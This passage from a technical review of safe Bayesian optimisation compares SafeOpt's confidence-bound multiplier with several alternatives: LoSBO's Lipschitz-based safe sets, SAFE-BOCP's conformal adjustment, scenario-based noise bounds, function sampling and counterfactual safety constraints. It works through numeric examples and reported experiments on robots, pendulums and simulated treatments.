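With $\beta = 3$, C's lower bound is $0.9 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.3$, so the learner is not allowed to try it. If the correlation between B and C is 0.2, even an exact reading of 1.5 at B, the top of B's range, would leave C's lower bound just below zero. The learner therefore cannot reach D, whichever acquisition function it uses.

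With $\beta = 1$, D's lower bound is $0.5 - 0.5 = 0$, which is just enough. UCB with the same $\beta$ scores D at 1.5 and B at 1.2, so the learner tries D immediately. It needs no safety exploration, but it takes a 16 per cent risk. Between these extremes, raising $\beta$ only slightly, from 2 to 2.2, nearly quadruples the number of trials of C.

All these risk figures are correct only if the GP is right. If its standard deviations are half as large as they should be, a learner with $\beta = 2$ certifies D at once, as a learner with a correct model and $\beta = 1$ would, and estimates the risk at 2.3 per cent when it is really 16 per cent.

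### Constants in place of the formula

Researchers set $\beta$ to a constant because Chowdhury and Gopalan's formula often gives bounds too wide to be useful. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, by Fiedler and colleagues, lists $\beta = 2$ for Berkenkamp and colleagues' quadrotor, 3 in two other papers, and 4 for GoSafeOpt. These choices have worked well on real machines. But nobody can tune the constant beforehand when every trial must be safe, because a trial that shows $\beta$ is too small is unsafe.

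Fiedler and colleagues suggest going back to a formula, but a tighter one. It replaces the maximum information gain with a quantity that the learner can calculate from the options it has tried:

$$\beta_t = B + \frac{R}{\sqrt{\lambda}}\sqrt{\ln\det\!\big(I + K_t/\lambda\big) + 2\ln(1/\delta)}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is the GP's assumed noise variance, $K_t$ holds the covariances among the tried options, and $B$ is again the limit on the function's norm. $\beta$ never falls below $B$, however precise the readings are. The functions in their main tests have a norm of 10, so the correct $\beta$ is above 10, more than five times the usual constant of 2. With a $\beta$ that large, none of the four options in the example would qualify.

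The experiment used 100 random functions, each serving as both objective and constraint. Each method ran 10,000 times on every function, starting from two safe options. The three versions with the formula used a failure probability of 1 per cent but different values of $B$. LoSBO is the paper's own method. In the table, "never started" is the paper's category for runs that did not get going, presumably because the learner could not certify any option beyond the two it started with.

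| Method | Never started | Unsafe runs, average | Unsafe runs, worst function | Final performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt, $\beta = 2$ | 1.9% | 3.95% | 28.6% | 88.8% |
| Formula, $B = 2.5$ (too low) | 3.2% | 0.86% | 13.4% | 88.8% |
| Formula, $B = 10$ (correct) | 30.4% | 0 | 0 | 82.5% |
| Formula, $B = 20$ (too high) | 68.3% | 0 | 0 | 76.7% |
| LoSBO, $\beta = 2$ | 0.02% | 0 | 0 | 90.9% |

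With $\beta = 2$, the worst of the 100 functions had 2,862 unsafe runs out of 10,000, while the average was about 4 per cent. A user has only one function, though, and cannot tell in advance whether unsafe runs will be common for it. In a separate check on 100 random functions, the bounds with $\beta = 2$ failed to contain the whole function in 27 per cent of simulated data sets, and the rate varied widely between functions.

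The correct formula prevented every violation, but nearly a third of the runs never started. It was also more cautious than necessary, since the researchers had allowed failures in 1 per cent of runs and saw none in a million. When they doubled $B$ as an extra precaution, more than two thirds of the runs never started.

### A norm that nobody knows

A user would therefore need to know $B$ quite accurately. According to Fiedler and colleagues, there is currently no way to derive a numerical limit on the norm from realistic knowledge of a practical problem. An engineer may know that a motor's temperature changes gradually with the current, but not what norm this implies in the function space of a particular kernel. The engineer also cannot simply pick a very large number, because it is unclear what counts as large and a large $B$ stops the learner from expanding.

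Even the right norm for the true function does not help if the kernel is wrong. In another test, Fiedler and colleagues gave the GP a length scale four times too long, which amounts to assuming that the functions are much smoother than they were. They report violations in 12.57 per cent of all runs, but only 943 unsafe runs out of 10,000 (9.43 per cent) for the worst function. These figures can't both be right, because the worst function's failure rate can't be below the average, but either rate is far too high when every trial is supposed to be safe.

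### Limiting the slope instead

Their method, LoSBO (Lipschitz-only safe Bayesian optimisation), removes the GP from the safety test. The user supplies the Lipschitz constant $L$ and a limit $E$ on the size of the noise. After each trial, the learner adds the options that the latest reading can certify:

$$S_t = S_{t-1} \cup \{x : y_{t-1} - E - L\,d(x_{t-1}, x) \ge 0\},$$

where $y_{t-1}$ is the reading of $s$. If the reading is 0.8, $E = 0.1$ and $L = 2$, the learner adds every option within a distance of 0.35. The GP still produces the lists of maximisers and expanders, but it no longer affects safety. If $L$ and $E$ are correct, every trial is certain to be safe, not just probably safe, whatever kernel and $\beta$ the user picks.

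LoSBO also expanded more easily than SafeOpt with the correct formula, as the table shows. However, the researchers calculated $L$ from the test functions, which a user could not do. Estimating $L$ from data takes trials, and those trials already have to be safe.

LoSBO also loses SafeOpt's guarantee that the learner eventually explores everything reachable. Fiedler and colleagues suspect that LoSBO can fail to explore in some cases, although they never saw this happen. LoSBO also suits problems with precise readings, because its safety test uses each reading separately and the learner cannot average out the noise by repeating a trial. In the four-option example, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5. Normal noise has no strict limit, but suppose the user sets $E$ at four standard deviations, or 2. With $L = 1$, a reading at C would have to be at least 3 to certify D, although $s$ at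 C is only about 0.9.

Because $\beta$ no longer affects safety, the user can raise it to make the learner explore more. Fiedler and colleagues used this in a simpler method that runs GP-UCB inside LoSBO's safe set, without a list of expanders. On one-dimensional functions, it did only slightly worse than LoSBO and beat SafeOpt with the formula. They suggest that the optimism of $\beta = 2$ made up for the missing expanders. The test used the same function for the objective and for safety, so it does not show whether optimism about the objective is enough when safety depends on a separate function.

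### Becoming cautious after a violation

Zhang, Park and Simeone (2023), in *Bayesian Optimization with Formal Safety Guarantees via Online Conformal Prediction*, assume nothing about the shape of $s$ but accept that a chosen share $\alpha$ of the trials may be unsafe. Their algorithm, SAFE-BOCP, runs SafeOpt but adjusts $\beta$ after every trial using online conformal prediction, a general technique that widens prediction intervals when they have recently been wrong too often and narrows them when they have been right.

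The learner keeps a running score $v$ of how far violations exceed the target:

$$v_{t+1} = v_t + \eta\,(\text{err}_t - \alpha_0).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the trial was unsafe and 0 otherwise, $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and $\alpha_0$ is a target close to $\alpha$ that makes the guarantee hold exactly over $T$ trials. If $v$ is between 0 and 1, the learner sets $\beta$ so that a normal variable would lie within $\beta$ standard deviations of its mean with probability $v$. If $v$ is negative, $\beta$ is zero. If $v$ is 1 or more, $\beta$ is infinite, and the learner may try only its safe seed.

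Suppose a run has 50 trials, $\alpha = 0.3$, $\eta = 2$, and $v$ starts at zero. Then $\alpha_0$ is about 0.28, so an unsafe trial raises $v$ by 1.45 and a safe one lowers it by 0.55. After one violation, the learner must return to the seed. That trial is safe and lowers $\beta$ to 1.6, and two more safe trials lower it to 0.45 and then to zero. Once $\beta$ is zero, the learner may try any option whose estimated $s$ is not negative, including D.

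SAFE-BOCP therefore treats violations as a budget. Safe trials build it up, and the learner takes more risks until a violation occurs. After ten safe trials in a row from the start, $v$ is −5.5, and $\beta$ would stay at zero through the next three violations. The guarantee caps only the number of violations, so a serious crash counts the same as a reading slightly below the limit. SAFE-BOCP also doesn't suit a user who wants no violations, because the learner becomes more cautious only after one occurs.

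Zhang and colleagues compared SAFE-BOCP with SafeOpt on one-dimensional functions, averaging results across 1,000 experiments. In one test they gave both methods a length scale three times too long and allowed up to 30 per cent of the 50 trials to be unsafe. SAFE-BOCP stayed within this limit throughout and reached 97.5 per cent of the best safe value by trial 20. SafeOpt reached 94.5 per cent by trial 25, by which point more than 30 per cent of its trials had been unsafe.

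Allowing violations helps much less when the safety model is right, so a user who trusts the model gains little from it. In a 20-trial test with the correct kernel and a sufficient $B$, SafeOpt reached about 83 per cent of the best value without a violation. SAFE-BOCP reached 84.5 per cent when up to 10 per cent of its trials could be unsafe.

Noise makes the method more conservative, because the learner can no longer be sure whether a trial was unsafe. Zhang and colleagues count a trial as a violation if its reading falls below a threshold somewhat above zero, which they derive from a known limit on the tails of the noise. For 25 trials, a 90 per cent guarantee and normal noise, the threshold is about 2.6 standard deviations, or 1.3 in the four-option example. Trials of A are safe, with $s$ about 1.0, but about 74 per cent of them would count as violations, so the learner would spend most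 of the run at its seed.

### Simulating the noise

The formula for $\beta$ also assumes that large errors in the readings are as rare as they are under a normal distribution. Some sensors produce large errors more often than that, and the size of the errors may depend on the setting under test. *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (Tokmak, Schön and Baumann, 2025) instead assumes that the user can simulate the noise, but it still requires the norm $B$.

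In each round, the learner draws simulated noise values, called scenarios, and takes the largest absolute value as its limit on the real noise. With a permitted failure rate of 10 per cent and a confidence of 99.9 per cent, it needs 71 draws in the first round and 171 in the 200th if there is one unknown function. Let $\bar e_i$ be the limit from round $i$. The multiplier is

$$\beta_t = B + \sqrt{\frac{\lambda_{\max}}{\eta}}\,\sqrt{\bar e_1^2 + \dots + \bar e_t^2},$$

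where $\eta$ is now the noise variance that the GP assumes and $\lambda_{\max}$ is a number below 1 that depends on the trials so far.

This formula limits expansion in a way that the usual one does not. If the learner tries one option $t$ times, the standard deviation there shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\eta/t}$, but $\beta$ grows roughly as $\sqrt{t/\eta}$ times the noise limit. Their product settles at the noise limit, so the lower bound stays at least that far below the estimate however often the learner repeats the trial. With the noise of the four-option example, the limit would typically be about 1.3, so neither A nor C could ever qualify through its own bound. The method needs noise that is small compared with the safety margins.

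Tokmak and colleagues state that a whole run is safe with the chosen probability, but their argument limits the chance of excessive noise only in each round separately. A 10 per cent chance per round adds up over a long run. A single excess need not make the bounds fail, because $\beta$ depends on the combined size of all the noise values. They also prove that the learner gets close to the best reachable option if it finishes, but not that it always finishes.

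They illustrate the benefit with heavy-tailed noise that grows with the setting. SafeOpt with the standard bounds ran an unsafe trial, and their version did not. But they had set the standard method's noise limit $R$ to 0.00001, while the noise at a setting of 0.5 had a standard deviation of about 0.1, ten thousand times larger. The example shows that a badly wrong noise limit is dangerous, but it doesn't test how the standard method would perform with a sensible one. In a simulation of a Franka robot arm, their algorithm tuned two control parameters over 200 trials without a violation and improved the reward. They simply set the norm to 1 for this task, so the test does not solve the problem Fiedler and colleagues raised.

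### Simulating the function

*Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification*, published by the same group in April 2026, removes the norm. The user supplies a recipe for generating random functions that behave like the unknown one. Each might be a sum of waves with random heights, or of steps if the unknown function may jump. The learner then works out its bounds as follows.

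1. It generates a random function and random noise for the readings so far.
2. It adjusts the function as little as possible to make it agree with those readings after subtracting the simulated noise.
3. It repeats this many times and takes the lowest and highest value at each option as the bounds.

This method has no $\beta$, but the number of generated functions has the same effect, because more functions give wider bounds. In one example with 1,000 options, a standard theorem required 21,338 functions, but only 41 of them touched the bounds anywhere. A newer theorem uses this kind of count to reduce the number required, in this case to 674. If the values at an option are normally distributed, the lowest of 674 draws is on average about 3.1 standard deviations below the mean, and the lowest of 21,338 is about 4.0 below. Bounds of either width would exclude C in the four-option example,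 but using 674 functions leaves more room for expansion.

If the real function comes from the same distribution as the generated ones, each trial is safe with a chosen probability, which is 90 per cent in the experiments. This guarantee is weak over a whole run, because if each of 20 trials carried an independent risk of 10 per cent, the chance that all of them were safe would be 12 per cent.

In a simulated test, the learner found the best option in 30 trials without a safety violation, but the researchers had generated the test function from the same model the learner used. They then tuned two gains of a real Furuta pendulum, a pendulum mounted on a rotating arm. The arm had to stay within 90 degrees of its starting position and the pendulum within 45 degrees of upright. Both stayed within their limits in all 20 trials, and the pendulum swung much less under the final controller than under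 the initial one. For this experiment the researchers had to guess the model, and the guess worked. They leave the effects of a bad guess to future work.

### Safety relative to a treatment the patient did not receive

Some safety limits depend on something nobody can observe. A doctor may require that a new drug not leave a patient much worse off than the standard drug would have, but if the patient takes the new drug, the doctor can't see how the standard one would have worked. Avery, Castro da Silva and Jensen address this case in *Safe Bayesian Optimization with Counterfactual Policies*, published in July 2026.

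They first predict the patient's outcome under the standard treatment. They then look at how far similar predictions fell short for past patients and add a margin that covers all but a share $\epsilon$ of those errors. If $Y(x)$ is the outcome of the new treatment, $U$ the prediction plus the margin, and $\omega$ the loss that the doctor will tolerate, the constraint is

$$s(x) = Y(x) - U + \omega \ge 0.$$

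Suppose the new drug lowers a patient's blood pressure by 12 points, the prediction for the standard drug is 10, and the doctor tolerates a loss of 2. With a margin of 3, $s$ is 1 and the trial counts as safe. Raising the margin to 6 lowers $s$ to −2, so the trial counts as a violation even though the new drug probably worked better.

SAFE-BOCP then controls the rate of these apparent violations. The learner targets a lower rate, $(\alpha - \epsilon)/(1 - \epsilon)$, to allow for patients whose outcome under the standard treatment would have exceeded $U$. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this is about 0.04. If the constraint contains four such predictions, only about 0.01 remains, and the learner can hardly explore.

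The guarantee requires the past patients to be comparable with the new ones, at least after researchers give more weight to past patients who resemble the new ones. It also requires enough records. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and equal weights, the margin would be infinite with fewer than 99 past patients, so every new treatment would count as a violation.

Avery and colleagues tested the method on a simulated chemical reaction and on film recommendations, with $\alpha = 0.1$, $\epsilon = 0.01$ and ten random seeds. In the reaction, the learner adjusted temperature and acidity to increase the yield, and a related quality measure had to stay close to its value under the standard settings. Apparent violations stayed below 10 per cent on both tasks, and only a few of them were real. Ordinary Bayesian optimisation far exceeded the limit. A version that knew the true outcome of the standard option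 came closer to 10 per cent, so the margin made the learner more cautious than necessary.

The lost expansion appears as trials in which the learner falls back on the standard option. This happened more often when the tolerance was small, the data were noisy or the predictions were poor. Wrong weights made the learner unsafe, but these three conditions did not. For studies in which the patients change gradually, the researchers propose using the standard treatment in every second trial to keep the records up to date. They also caution that controlling the rate of violations is not enough for most high-risk uses, such as medicine.

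### Does any repair do without prior knowledge?

A learner that must keep every trial safe needs prior knowledge, because trying safe options gives it no information about unrelated ones. Without that knowledge, it must either accept some safety violations or stay with the initial options known to be safe.

SAFE-BOCP is the only one of these methods that needs no knowledge of how $s$ behaves, because it accepts violations. The user must instead know that the violations will be tolerable, which is easy to judge for film recommendations but not for an untested drug, where the severity of the harm may be as uncertain as its probability.

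The other repairs replace one assumption with another. LoSBO requires a limit on the slope instead of the norm, the function-based method requires a realistic recipe for generating functions, and the counterfactual method requires comparable patients. In reinforcement learning, SOOPER relies on the prior policy being safe. The new assumptions can be just as dangerous when wrong, but they may be easier to check. An engineer can often work out from physics how fast a temperature may rise, or look at a few generated functions and judge whether they are plausible.

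The kind of knowledge the learner is given also affects how much it can explore. In Fiedler and colleagues' tests, SafeOpt with the correct norm was as safe as LoSBO with correct limits on slope and noise. But 30 per cent of SafeOpt's runs never started, compared with 0.02 per cent of LoSBO's. With noisier readings, SafeOpt could do better than LoSBO because it can average them and LoSBO cannot.
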